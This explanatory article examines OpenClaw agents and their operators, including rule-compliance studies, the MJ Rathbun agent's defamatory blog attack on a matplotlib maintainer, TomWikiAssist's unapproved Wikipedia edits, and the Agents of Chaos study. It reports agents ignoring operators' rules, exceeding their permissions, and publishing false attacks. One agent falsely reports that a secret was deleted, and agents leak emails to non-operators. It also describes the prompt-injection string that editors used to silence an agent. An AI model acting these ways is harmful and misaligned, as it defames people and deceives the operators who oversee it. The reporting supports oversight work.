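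The researchers should give every agent the same wake-up message and publish how often each one posted. To measure harm, they could put invented private facts in USER.md and hostile instructions in the feed, then count how many facts the agents leaked and how many instructions they followed. The researchers should also test each set of rules on several models, because a rule that works on one may fail on another.

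### How often agents follow a written rule

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar marker-comment rule in four wordings on 86 programming tasks. A session counted as compliant only if every function had the comment. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78 percent of sessions when the rule was a direct order and 71 percent when it was a prohibition ("Never add or modify..."). For Claude Sonnet 5, the same change of wording cut compliance from 72 to 17 percent. Two open-weight models stayed below 21 percent with all four wordings. The researchers tried only one sentence per style, so the exact wording may matter as much as the style. Still, an operator can't assume that a rule one model follows will be followed by another.

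Adding the marker comment doesn't stop the agent from doing anything else. Agents follow rules less often when the rules require them to hold back, as Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They asked four coding agents to fix problems in software projects, some of which banned AI contributions or reserved certain steps for a human. Without help, no agent declined or handed over the step. Copying the ban word for word into AGENTS.md left three agents at zero and raised the fourth, which ran on GPT-5.5, to 10 percent. When the researchers named the broken rule after a run and asked the agent to withdraw its work, at best 23 percent of runs ended in a withdrawal. The same kind of feedback got agents to run a missing test in at least 90 percent of cases. The user's request to fix the problem conflicted with the project's ban,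 so the result may overstate how readily an agent ignores its own operator. But in the Columbia experiment, "do not post unless necessary" also required agents to hold back, and it conflicted with an order to comment.

Agents also break rules they have read. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that arrange care for patients, reports permission violations in 29 percent of runs in which the agent had read the relevant rule and 39 percent of runs in which it hadn't. Some models seem to weigh a rule against other considerations. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed a firmly worded regulation until the researchers added a small penalty for breaking it. Compliance then fell to 34 percent, perhaps because the model treated the penalty as something it could accept in exchange for breaking the rule. Compliance returned to 100 percent when enforcement was high.

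An agent can also lose an instruction. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete. She says she told it to "Confirm before acting" (Fortune, 2026), but it started deleting her inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue thought her inbox was so large that OpenClaw had summarised the conversation and left out her instruction. A rule in AGENTS.md is less likely to be lost this way, because OpenClaw inserts that file again on every turn, as an appendix to *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains. By default, though, OpenClaw truncates any file longer than 20,000 characters.

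### One rule written both ways

OpenClaw's developers draw the same distinction. In their security guide, OpenClaw calls guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and leaves hard enforcement to tool permissions, approvals and sandboxes. The rule that an agent must not rewrite its own personality is a good example, and it matters in the case of MJ Rathbun, whose SOUL.md the next section covers. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) includes a SOUL.md in OpenClaw's style that ends with this instruction:

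```
Don't modify this file. Read only.
```

A few lines earlier, the same file encourages the agent to update its files because they are its memory. The model has to reconcile the two instructions and may treat a small improvement to its personality as an update, in which case nothing prevents the edit.

An operator can enforce the rule in OpenClaw's settings instead:

```
agents: {
  defaults: {
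    sandbox: { mode: "all", workspaceAccess: "ro" }
  }
}
```

This runs every session in a sandbox where the working folder is read-only ("ro"), and OpenClaw disables the agent's tools for writing and editing files. The model can still conclude that its operator would welcome a change to SOUL.md, but it will fail if it tries to make the change.

Blocking only the "write", "edit" and "apply_patch" tools doesn't protect SOUL.md if the agent can still run shell commands, because it can use one to overwrite the file. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns about this mistake. The operator should also switch off the sandbox's "elevated" mode, which runs commands outside the sandbox. This set-up also prevents the agent from saving notes to its memory files, which are in the same folder as SOUL.md.

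The "Ask first" rule for public posts is harder to convert. An operator can require approval for every command, and OpenClaw will then run a command only if its policy permits it and the operator approves. But an agent that uses Moltbook through commands runs them both to read the feed and to post, so the operator would get requests for both. OpenClaw's tool permissions don't help because, according to its *Policy as code*, they filter tools by name and not by what a tool does. The remaining option is a separate program like the one that would have helped the bookkeeper.

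Even that program could not apply most of Ghost's rules, because it could not tell whether a post is necessary or accurate. An operator has to make those judgements personally or leave them to the model. For any action that would do serious harm if the model judged wrongly, the operator should use enforced permissions.

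## MJ Rathbun: an agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. If its operator's account is true, nobody read the attack before it went online, and the only limits on what the agent could publish were sentences in its configuration files.

The programmer was Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Much of the public evidence comes from four posts on his blog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He was both the target and the main investigator, but he released the activity data he relied on and listed the evidence against his own view.

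### The code and the attack

Matplotlib is open source, so anyone can propose a change to it on GitHub by opening a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or closes. Shambaugh had found a small speed improvement for the library and described it in an issue, a public note of work to be done. He says that writing up the issue and measuring the gain took longer than making the change would have. The maintainers set such tasks aside for new programmers, who learn from them and may stay with the project.

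The agent made the change in three places and opened a pull request. It reported that the running time fell by 36 percent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh recognised the author as an AI agent and closed the request, explaining that the issue was for human contributors. Matplotlib's policy also required any new code to involve a human who could show they understood it.

The agent then used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and his earlier work on matplotlib. After finding that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed-up from him, it accused him of hypocrisy. On February 11 it published a post of about 1,100 words on its blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In the post, it claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh, it also used personal information from elsewhere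 on the internet and presented invented details as fact.

Next, the agent commented on the closed pull request, linking to the post and telling Shambaugh that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. Willison's blog entry *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), named after Shambaugh's, preserves the comment. The agent's first link was wrong, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one.

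A second post from the same day, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), logs these events. It looks like an ordinary work report, with commands, error messages and next steps, but one heading is "Counterattack" and one lesson is "Research is weaponizable". The next steps included watching whether Shambaugh responded and documenting future incidents. The log doesn't mention an operator.

The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted it from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog argued that he could have avoided the quarrel by giving this reason at the start. But the maintainers reached that conclusion only in later discussion, and it seems a lot to ask volunteers to word a routine refusal so that it doesn't trigger an attack by an agent.

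### The apology and the six days

By February 12 the agent had apologised under the pull request and on its blog, but it left the attack online and kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh published his first post that day. He asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred, and to tell him which model the agent used and what its SOUL.md contained.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. His count was informal and he was the target of the attack, but readers who saw only the agent's version could plausibly have believed it. He also thought he had been unusually well prepared, because he knew how OpenClaw worked, had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours on a reply the same day.

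The technology magazine Ars Technica also published false statements about Shambaugh when its article on the attack attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written, as 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports. The magazine withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotes, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh took some comfort in this, because readers knew whom to blame and the people responsible corrected the record, whereas nobody had yet taken responsibility for the agent.

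The operator came forward six days after the attack, in an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They called the project a "social experiment" and apologised to Shambaugh "if" it had personally harmed him, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The agent published a last post about its own configuration, and the account became inactive. *The incredibly strange behavior of MJ Rathbun*, a post on the security company Sysdig's community forum, notes that the attack had by then disappeared from the blog, though copies survived.

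The operator has not explained why the agent kept running for those six days. They say that at some point the agent told them about negative feedback and they replied, "you should act more professional". In a confused comment on GitHub, the agent described similar guidance to work things out with maintainers and not waste tokens (the units of text that model vendors charge for) on arguing. Neither account includes an instruction to take the attack down. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

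Shambaugh warned that no company can switch off OpenClaw agents centrally, since they run on people's own computers. That is true, but GitHub hosted this agent's account and blog, so it could have suspended the account and removed the blog. This would have stopped the agent from publishing there, though the program would have kept running.

### How the operator had set it up

The operator says they told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and open pull requests, then gave it "very little guidance". Shambaugh quotes much of the operator's statement in his fourth post. Each part of the setup saved the operator some work or risk, and most parts also removed a chance for a person to stop the attack.

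The operator had the agent create and manage its own scheduled tasks for almost everything it did, including checking for mentions, finding projects, submitting code and responding to issues. An operator who writes the schedule knows roughly what an agent will do and when, but this agent could add or change a task without anyone reviewing it first. It probably learned that Shambaugh had closed its request through one of these scheduled checks.

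The operator also told the agent to blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of messages. The agent's progress reports were therefore public, and anyone could read about a problem as soon as the operator could. The agent's post about Shambaugh would have done him no harm in a private log. The arrangement may also explain why the agent responded with a blog post at all. It had been told to write frequently and to document its dealings on GitHub, so a post about a rejected pull request was routine, though the contents of this one were unusual.

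The agent sometimes brought a comment or mention to the operator, who usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator was telling the agent not to ask for a person's judgement when it would have helped most. If the agent's AGENTS.md still contained OpenClaw's default rule about asking before public posts, replies like this would have overridden it.

The operator switched between models from several vendors so that no one company could see all of the agent's activity. Each vendor would have received the context for the calls it handled, perhaps including the research on Shambaugh, but none could have followed the agent's work from one day to the next. Switching vendors also makes it harder to trace the operator through a vendor's logs. Shambaugh had asked which model the agent ran on, and he reports being told only that there were several.

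The agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had its own accounts. This was a sensible way to protect the operator's private data, but it did not protect the people the agent wrote about, because the agent could still publish anything. The separate accounts also kept the operator's name off the agent's work. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them.

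### What anyone can check

The operator's statement is detailed and in places unflattering, which makes it more believable, but most of it has no independent support. In one crucial line, the operator writes that they "did tell it what to say", although the surrounding denials suggest that they left out "not".

| Claim | Evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The account submitted the code, published the attack and linked to it | Public pages on GitHub | Yes |
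| The account was active day and night for 59 hours | GitHub data that Shambaugh collected and released | Yes |
| The author of the statement had access to the agent's blog | The statement appeared there | Yes, but this doesn't identify the author |
| The published SOUL.md is the one the agent used | The operator and the agent posted matching text, though the agent's copy lacked the last several lines | No, because the operator could have supplied both |
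| The agent used a virtual machine and several vendors | The operator's statement | No |
| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand | The operator's statement | No |
| The operator corrected the agent only afterwards | The operator's statement and the agent's confused comment | No |

Before anyone came forward, Shambaugh proposed that people claiming to be the operator send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Doing this or publishing on the blog would prove that someone controls an account, but that person could still lie about what happened.

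In *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent says it is also exploring ways to earn cryptocurrency that could pay for its own API access. The operator's summary of the agent's main task doesn't mention this aim, and no public evidence shows whether the operator wrote it or the agent added it.

### A mild personality file

The SOUL.md the operator published is short and in plain English. It describes the agent as important and as a "scientific programming God", whereas OpenClaw's default file describes an agent as "becoming someone".

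The line in the file that best fits the attack is "Don't stand down", which is followed by instructions not to let humans or other AIs bully or intimidate the agent, and to push back when necessary. The line applies only if the agent is right, but the model itself judges that. Once the model had classed an ordinary refusal as discrimination, the instruction to push back applied. Another line instructed the agent to have strong opinions and stop hedging, and the attack presented guesses about Shambaugh's motives as facts. A line about championing free speech may have made publication seem more justified.

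"Call things out" probably mattered too, though the instruction was to tell the user when they were about to do something dumb, and the agent publicly criticized a stranger. The main restraint in the file was "Don't be an asshole", along with a ban on leaking private information, and the operator added that everything else was fair game. The file left it to the model to judge whether a harsh post about a named person was rude or a way of standing up for itself.

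The agent didn't follow all of SOUL.md, however. The file required brevity and called for charm over cruelty, but the attack was long and unkind. The Contrarian agent in the Columbia experiment suggests that a personality file can make an agent much more argumentative, but one incident isn't enough to isolate the effect of any single line.

Shambaugh was struck most by how unremarkable the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually requires a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training, often with layers of role-play or strange strings of characters. The file used no such techniques. The newsletter writer Theahura, whom Shambaugh quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". A scanner looking for malicious instructions would have had little to flag, and an operator rereading the file might have found it only a bit cocky. Many other operators have presumably written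 something similar, since some of its lines are only stronger versions of OpenClaw's defaults.

All this depends on the file being genuine and complete. If the operator also told the agent in a chat message to attack Shambaugh, we can infer very little from the mildness of SOUL.md.

### Three explanations and their odds

After the operator's statement, Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted autonomously, meaning that the operator had not instructed, reviewed or approved the attack. He gave a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human had posed as an agent. These figures are his personal judgements, not calculations from a model.

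Shambaugh's best evidence against a human impostor is the activity record, which Robert Lehmann, who had answered his call for help with forensic tools, showed him how to extract from GitHub. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. The research and the two long posts also came too quickly for a person to produce by hand, and contained the kind of invented facts that language models produce. Shambaugh also looked for clues in the times of day, but the pattern probably reflected when Americans were awake, because the agent was often responding to other people.

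The writing supports the same conclusion. The agent's posts had the usual marks of machine prose, including heavy bold type and a uniformly serious tone, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes. The statement also used curly apostrophes, as if pasted from a word processor, whereas the agent's posts used straight ones.

Shambaugh notes, in favour of the impostor theory, that nobody had seen an attack like this before and that a Tsinghua University study had attributed about half of Moltbook's activity to humans posing as bots. Both points are weak evidence about this particular account, and 5 percent seems a reasonable probability for the theory.

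It is much harder to tell whether the agent attacked on its own or was told to. It would have worked through the night and written quickly in either case. The operator could message the agent at any time during the 59 hours, and by their own account usually sent five to ten words. A message that short, asking for a post about Shambaugh, would have left the same public traces as an autonomous attack.

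Shambaugh therefore has to rely on the operator's denial and on inferences about motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for a troll. Nobody had much reason to expect the post to become famous. The attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests that no one was paying close attention. The operator also eventually came forward when they could have stayed silent.

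However, the operator may have invented the whole statement. They are anonymous, apologised half-heartedly and waited six days. They may have wanted attention at a time of great excitement about OpenClaw. There was also money to be made, as someone launched a cryptocurrency named RATHBUN within a couple of hours of the story taking off on the forum Hacker News. Shambaugh thinks opportunists with no connection to the operator probably created it.

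There is good reason to doubt that the agent acted on its own. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but pointed out that a person could also easily tell one to do it while staying in full control. 404 Media concluded that there was no way of knowing from the information then available. A reader commenting on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. That objection still stands, because the operator later published a personality file but not the messages they had sent. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, was right to put "Allegedly" in the title of its entry (listed as *matplotlib*).

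Some sceptics cite the apology as evidence of a human. Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* treats it as a sign that someone was monitoring the agent, whereas Shambaugh sees it as evidence against a deliberate attack. Both could be right, since the operator might have ignored the agent until the complaints arrived and then told it to behave. Or the agent may have read the criticism under its pull request and apologised. A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signed as Évelyne thought the attack differed too much from the agent's usual tone and suspected that a person was role-playing through it. The abrupt change is some evidence for this, but it could also have occurred because the rejection was a new kind of event for the agent to write about.

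On this evidence, an autonomous attack still seems more likely than a directed one, mainly because the operator's setup made it so easy for the agent to attack without being told to. Odds of nearly four to one are about the highest the evidence supports, and may be slightly too high.

### Who wrote the combative lines

Shambaugh's 75 percent covers two possible histories, and he doesn't say how likely each one is. In one, the operator wrote a combative SOUL.md at the start and was careless about the consequences. In the other, the operator began with something closer to the default, and the agent gradually rewrote it, influenced by what it read and did. OpenClaw's default file included an invitation for the agent to change it, describing it as "yours to evolve", and the operator's version kept the invitation.

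The operator says they don't know when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech were added to the file or changed. They also say the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, where it would have read a lot of text from other agents. Many lines in the file look like AI writing, but others look human, especially "Your a scientific programming God!" and the free speech line, which misspells "amendment".

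The free speech line is evidence for both histories. The operator can't say where it came from, but it contains a spelling mistake that a language model would be unlikely to make by itself. The operator may have written the line and forgotten, or may have a reason to be vague. The agent could also have copied the misspelling from one of the operator's messages.

Public traces can't show who wrote SOUL.md, because the file was on the operator's machine. GitHub recorded what the agent did, but the same final file would have led to the same actions whoever wrote it. The operator published only one version, after the attack, so there are no earlier versions to compare. Style is a weak guide to authorship, since people paste in text from chatbots and the default file already sounds like a chatbot. The agent's own copy doesn't help either, because the lines missing from the end would have included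 the invitation to edit the file.

Shambaugh had asked for the history of SOUL.md for this reason. A full audit record would include dated copies of the file, along with the messages and tool calls around each change. SOUL.md included an instruction to inform the user of any changes to it, so if the agent obeyed, the operator may have received a message about each edit, but the operator has not published any. Making the file read-only from the start would have prevented the agent from editing it.

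Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between, with the operator supplying several lines, the agent adding and changing others, and nobody closely monitoring the result.

### Whether it matters who was steering

Shambaugh replies to the sceptics that the harm is the same whether a person ordered the attack or the agent acted unprompted, which he calls "a distinction with little difference". If a person ordered it, one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without being found. If the agent acted unprompted, software is already attacking people who get in its way. He argues that in both situations the case shows personal attacks to be easy to carry out, hard to trace and effective.

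Shambaugh is largely right about the effect on the person under attack. The post was equally false and public whoever had the idea, and the operator was equally hard to find. He also argues that it matters that the model complied, even if a human asked for the post, since ChatGPT or Claude would refuse such a request on their own websites. One of his readers doubted that they would refuse, because someone could ask for an emotional argument against discrimination without mentioning an attack.

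The same reader objected that it matters very much who did it, since people can use an agent's supposed independence to excuse what they did on purpose. This objection is serious because, although Shambaugh's argument establishes that both dangers exist, this case is good evidence only for the one that occurred. If the operator ordered the attack, it was harassment with a new tool, and it provides little evidence of how often agents attack people unprompted.

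The remedy also depends on whether the operator intended the attack. Holding every post for approval, as the bookkeeper could have done, would probably have prevented an unintended attack, but an operator who wanted the attack would have approved it. Shambaugh would then have needed GitHub to remove the post, or some way to identify the operator and hold them liable.

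## TomWikiAssist: an agent that edited Wikipedia without bot approval

Shambaugh could respond only after the attack was online. Wikipedia tries to act earlier by requiring people to get approval before they let software edit the encyclopedia. In March 2026, an OpenClaw agent called TomWikiAssist edited articles without approval. Volunteers noticed within days and blocked the account, and the agent then complained about them on a blog and on Moltbook.

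The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI software for financial modelling. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026) reports that he thought important subjects were missing from Wikipedia and that his agent could probably do a decent job of adding them. He gave the agent a general direction to write what it found interesting, according to Al Jazeera's *روبوت يحرر الموسوعة.. صدمة ويكيبيديا تكشف مستقبل المعرفة*, an Arabic account of an interview with him by the journalist Bill Adair. The agent's own account, TomWikiAssist (2026) in *The Interrogation*, says that the agent picked the articles and that Jacobs read none of the edits before they went live.

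### From the first edit to the block

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, a newsletter article based partly on Wikipedia's talk pages, dates the agent's first edits to the first week of March. Volunteer patrollers, who review every new article, recognised the agent's article "Long Bets" as AI writing and flagged it on March 6, at most five days after the first edits. The agent later wrote that it had been editing "for weeks", which conflicts with those dates. The newsletter's dates are the better evidence, and anyone can check them against the account's public list of edits.

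Neither The Wikipedian nor Gizmodo gives the number of edits. The agent named three articles as its own work, "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight", and Al Jazeera mentions a fourth, on holonic manufacturing. Accounts of the agent's pace differ. The agent said it was editing "at scale", and Al Jazeera lists its speed among the signs that gave it away. In The Wikipedian's view, it kept to the pace of a human editor.

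ForkLog credits a volunteer, SecretSpectre, with noticing the account first. When questioned, the agent said it was an AI, and it put a notice on its user page taking responsibility for the accuracy of what it added. One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers safety features in Claude, the Anthropic model behind the agent, and the agent stopped responding. Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

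Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page. Less than a week later, Lebleu asked there what the agent was for. It replied at length and volunteered its operator's full name. This was awkward for the editors because Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing users' identities, and they couldn't tell whether the name was right. An editor posted the string again, this time without effect. The agent responded with a conduct complaint alleging that the editor had called it a slur ("clanker"), that the string was harassment, and that asking who ran it was an attack on a private individual. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page.

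The accused editor found evidence in the project's code history on GitHub that Jacobs had changed the code between the two attempts. If so, Jacobs knew that Wikipedia's volunteers had found a way to silence his agent, and he stopped it from working. The agent said the string had no effect on it, and it could have gone silent the first time for another reason.

### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002. Its bot policy defines them as programs that generally make automated changes and need no further human decisions after launch.

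1. The operator creates a separate account whose name shows that it is automated, and identifies their own account on its user page. They remain responsible for everything the bot does and must repair any damage. They should also be an editor in good standing with experience of the kind of work the bot will do.
2. The operator files a public request stating precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. They must show that other editors want the task done.
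3. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, normally approves a short trial. The operator reviews the trial edits and fixes mistakes, while other editors ask questions and comment.
4. If the trial goes well and editors support the task, the group approves that task. The account then gets a "bot" flag, which relaxes some technical limits and hides its edits by default from the public feed of recent changes. A completely new task usually needs a new request.
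5. Any administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or strays outside its task. Many bots also have a stop button on their user page, which other editors can use without a block.

TomWikiAssist skipped the first four steps and conceded that the block was fair. It met the policy's definition of a bot because it made automated edits without a human decision on each, though it argued that it was neither quite a bot nor quite a person and that Wikipedia's policies weren't written for something in between. The policy also doesn't excuse an operator whose bot chose its own subjects.

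The agent's argument about the approval process is stronger, because that process suits programs that do one narrow job. Jacobs could not have stated precisely what his agent would do, because he had let it decide. He could have applied to run a narrower task, such as repairing dead links, but that would have been a different experiment.

A trial would also have been a weaker guide to later edits than it is for an ordinary bot. If a link-repair bot handles its first fifty pages correctly, the same code will probably handle the next five thousand. An agent that summarises one subject well may still invent a source for the next, and its operator can change the model or the configuration files at any time. The policy lets operators make small changes without asking, but it was written for ordinary code, so a new model could count as either a small change or a new bot. The bot flag, which saves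 patrollers' time by hiding thousands of identical link repairs, would also have hidden newly written paragraphs, the edits that most need their scrutiny.

Wikipedia's rules normally bar unsupervised bots even from correcting spelling, because their operators can't foresee every case in which an apparent mistake is correct. Writing whole articles takes far more judgement, so a general-purpose writing agent would have had almost no chance of approval.

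Under the policy, operators also should not use a bot's account to answer messages about the bot. With older bots, this rule mostly ensured that someone replied at all. TomWikiAssist could reply fluently, so editors spent days questioning the program instead of the person responsible for it. TomWikiAssist called this an interrogation, but editors would have had many of the answers beforehand from an approval request, including who ran the agent and for what purpose.

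Editing speed is a weaker sign of a bot than it used to be. The policy sets a customary ceiling of twenty edits a minute and requires approval for creating pages in bulk, for which editors had suggested a threshold of 25 or 50. An agent that writes one article a day stays well below both, so its pace would not alert anyone, but it still needs approval because the rule covers any bot that edits.

### The policy of March 20

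Two weeks after patrollers flagged "Long Bets", English Wikipedia prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to suggest copyedits to their own writing and to help with translation. Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous guideline only barred articles generated from scratch. In early March, the agent's new articles therefore broke both that guideline and the bot policy, while its edits to existing articles broke only the bot policy. Under the new rule, even an approved bot could not write article text with a language model.

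The Living Library reprints 404 Media's count of the vote, which was 40 to 2. Quartz gives the same figures but credits 404 Media and The Verge, so its figure is not an independent count. Adair mentions only overwhelming support in a discussion involving more than 40 editors, which is consistent with a total of 42 votes. A spokesperson for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, called the result a consensus decision by volunteers.

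Lebleu, who had blocked the agent, also proposed the new rule, but this case can't have been the main reason for it. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors had been debating the matter for months, and reports about language models were overwhelming them.

### Good edits and the people who check them

Jacobs called the ban an overreaction. The agent pointed out that it had cited verifiable sources and that its questioners barely mentioned the edits. Both complaints reflect a reasonable principle, that an encyclopedia should judge a sentence by whether it is true and well sourced, regardless of who or what wrote it. Jacobs also argued that agents could help people who know a subject but are put off by Wikipedia's formatting and citation rules. The edits seem to have done little harm. The Wikipedian found "Long Bets" competent, though not good enough to survive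 expert scrutiny, and thought the agent had caused more drama on its talk page than damage to the encyclopedia.

An agent can write a cited paragraph in seconds, but a person has to find and read the sources to verify it. Jacobs didn't check what TomWikiAssist wrote, so the work fell to volunteers who had not agreed to it. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than a human editor could, even one using a language model.

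Volunteers already have more of this work than they can easily do. *Notes from the Wiki AI Pre-Conference* (2026), on the Wikimedia movement's blog Diff, describes AIlog, a tool that looks for edit summaries that seem machine-written. Its presenter said that a new editor attempts edits with a language model roughly every thirty minutes on English Wikipedia, or about 48 a day. The figure doesn't separate out agents, and most of these editors are presumably people using chatbots. About 55 percent of the tool's flags are false alarms, which is good enough for sorting, but a person still has to examine each flag. The post describes editors' time and energy as the limit.

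Wikipedia judges the quality of automation during the approval trial. Editors have even let bots that revert vandalism run unsupervised with an agreed error rate. But they don't accept good edits as a defence for an operator who skipped the trial. One editor quoted in the bot policy compares approval to a driving licence, because a driver without one can get into trouble however well they drive.

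The volunteers' argument about accountability is at least as strong. The agent's promise to take responsibility for its edits meant little, because editors could not make it repair anything after the block and had no confirmed person to turn to. According to Al Jazeera, Jacobs later accepted full responsibility for the agent's errors and expressed some regret about its effect on editors. If he had accepted responsibility on Wikipedia before the first edit and read the drafts himself, the volunteers would have had much less to object to, although the text would still have broken the rules on AI writing.

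### Whose idea the protest was

In *The Interrogation*, dated March 12, the agent accepts the block but objects to how editors treated it afterwards. Many headlines instead presented it as angry about the ban. The agent doesn't mention in the post that it had made a conduct complaint. It also warned other agents on Moltbook about the string. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* made the posts widely known.

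Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience. Gizmodo concludes that the agent was performing personhood at its owner's direction. That goes further than the quotation, which is hedged and only concerns what the posts were about. Jacobs may have suggested a post and left the angle to the agent, or he may have supplied the grievance too. He objected to the string and to the editors' attempts to identify him, and the agent made the same two complaints in its post. Either could have picked them up from the other.

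The talk-page complaint is more likely to have been the agent's own idea, because it came during an exchange the agent was already having and Jacobs's remark doesn't cover it. But the apparent code change suggests that he was paying attention to the agent that week, so he could have prompted the complaint too. Unless we can see his messages to the agent, the posts are poor evidence that an agent will protest unprompted.

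### What a block could not reach

Wikipedia's administrators quickly stopped TomWikiAssist from editing Wikipedia, but they had no control over the program itself, which kept publishing on GitHub and Moltbook. The string was their one attempt to stop the agent itself. It could work only while the agent ran on Claude and passed the talk page's text to the model unfiltered, and Jacobs controlled both. The agent called it prompt injection, with some justification, since the editors were planting text to change its behaviour. Outsiders cannot rely on this method because it works only if the operator leaves that weakness in place.

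A block also does little against an operator who is willing to open another account. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which ignored warnings and connected through residential proxies, making its traffic look like that of ordinary households. Lebleu said Wikipedia had been lucky that TomWikiAssist was open about being an agent. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia has warned people who paste text with traces of chatbot output into its visual editor, but an agent that edits through the API never uses that editor.

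After a wave of reports about OpenAI agents reaching into other organisations' websites, the Wikimedia Foundation searched its own and in October found unapproved edits by agents it believes OpenAI operated, as *Wikimedia Detected Activity From OpenAI’s ‘Rogue’ Agents Across Its Platforms* (Gil, 2026) reports. The agents had also tried and failed to exploit a public note-taking tool. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the Foundation's statement that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers, and adds that the agents' heavy traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or data. It published these findings about five months after the outage, whereas patrollers had caught TomWikiAssist within a week by reading a new article.

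## Agents of Chaos: comparing what agents report with what they did

Wikipedia's patrollers could judge TomWikiAssist by its edits, which anyone can read. Much of an agent's work, such as sorting email, running commands and changing files, leaves no public record. The operator often learns about this work only from a short message the agent writes at the end. *Agents of Chaos* describes how a team based mainly at Northeastern University gave six OpenClaw agents access to do this kind of work in February 2026 and found that such messages were sometimes false.

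### Two weeks with six agents

Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine. It had an email account, memory files, an unrestricted command line, and an account on the chat service Discord, where people and other agents could message it. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. All six could rewrite their own configuration files.

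The team first gave the agents the names of lab members and told them to send each a greeting. It then invited colleagues to do whatever they liked with the agents, including trying to break them. Twenty AI researchers took part over two weeks. Some posed as an agent's operator, some applied emotional pressure, and some hid instructions in material the agents would read. The paper describes eleven main cases and five more in which the agents mostly resisted.

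These agents were less independent than the ones on Moltbook. People started most of the agents' actions. Scheduled jobs often failed until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10, and the agents rarely scheduled work unless told to. Most of the failures in Agents of Chaos therefore happened in conversation, with a person reading the replies. But that person was usually not the operator, who might know nothing about the conversation.

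### Obeying people other than the operator

The agents Doug and Mira did most of what a researcher with no authority over them asked. They listed, created and moved files and disclosed their contents, although none of this helped their operator. Ash disclosed more than they did. When a researcher claimed to be short of time, it gave him a list of 124 emails with their senders and subjects, and then the full text of nine. Most of the listed emails, and all nine that it gave in full, had nothing to do with him.

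No software failed in either case, so OpenClaw's run history would have shown no errors.

### Reporting a task as done

In one case, a researcher emailed the agent Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email. After she had pressed it for some time and twice approved a reset of its email program, Ash did the reset and reported that the secret was gone. It had erased only its own connection to the account. The operator opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He then had to reinstall the email software by hand.

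The false report spread. The next day, the operator asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day, and Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted confidential information". That agent had probably read Ash's post, and it recorded as fact a deletion that never happened.

Mira also made a promise that it may not have been able to keep. After Doug warned it about a researcher's requests, Mira said it would stop carrying them out. The team found no such rule in Mira's memory files, so it might have complied again in a new session.

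### Using resources unnoticed

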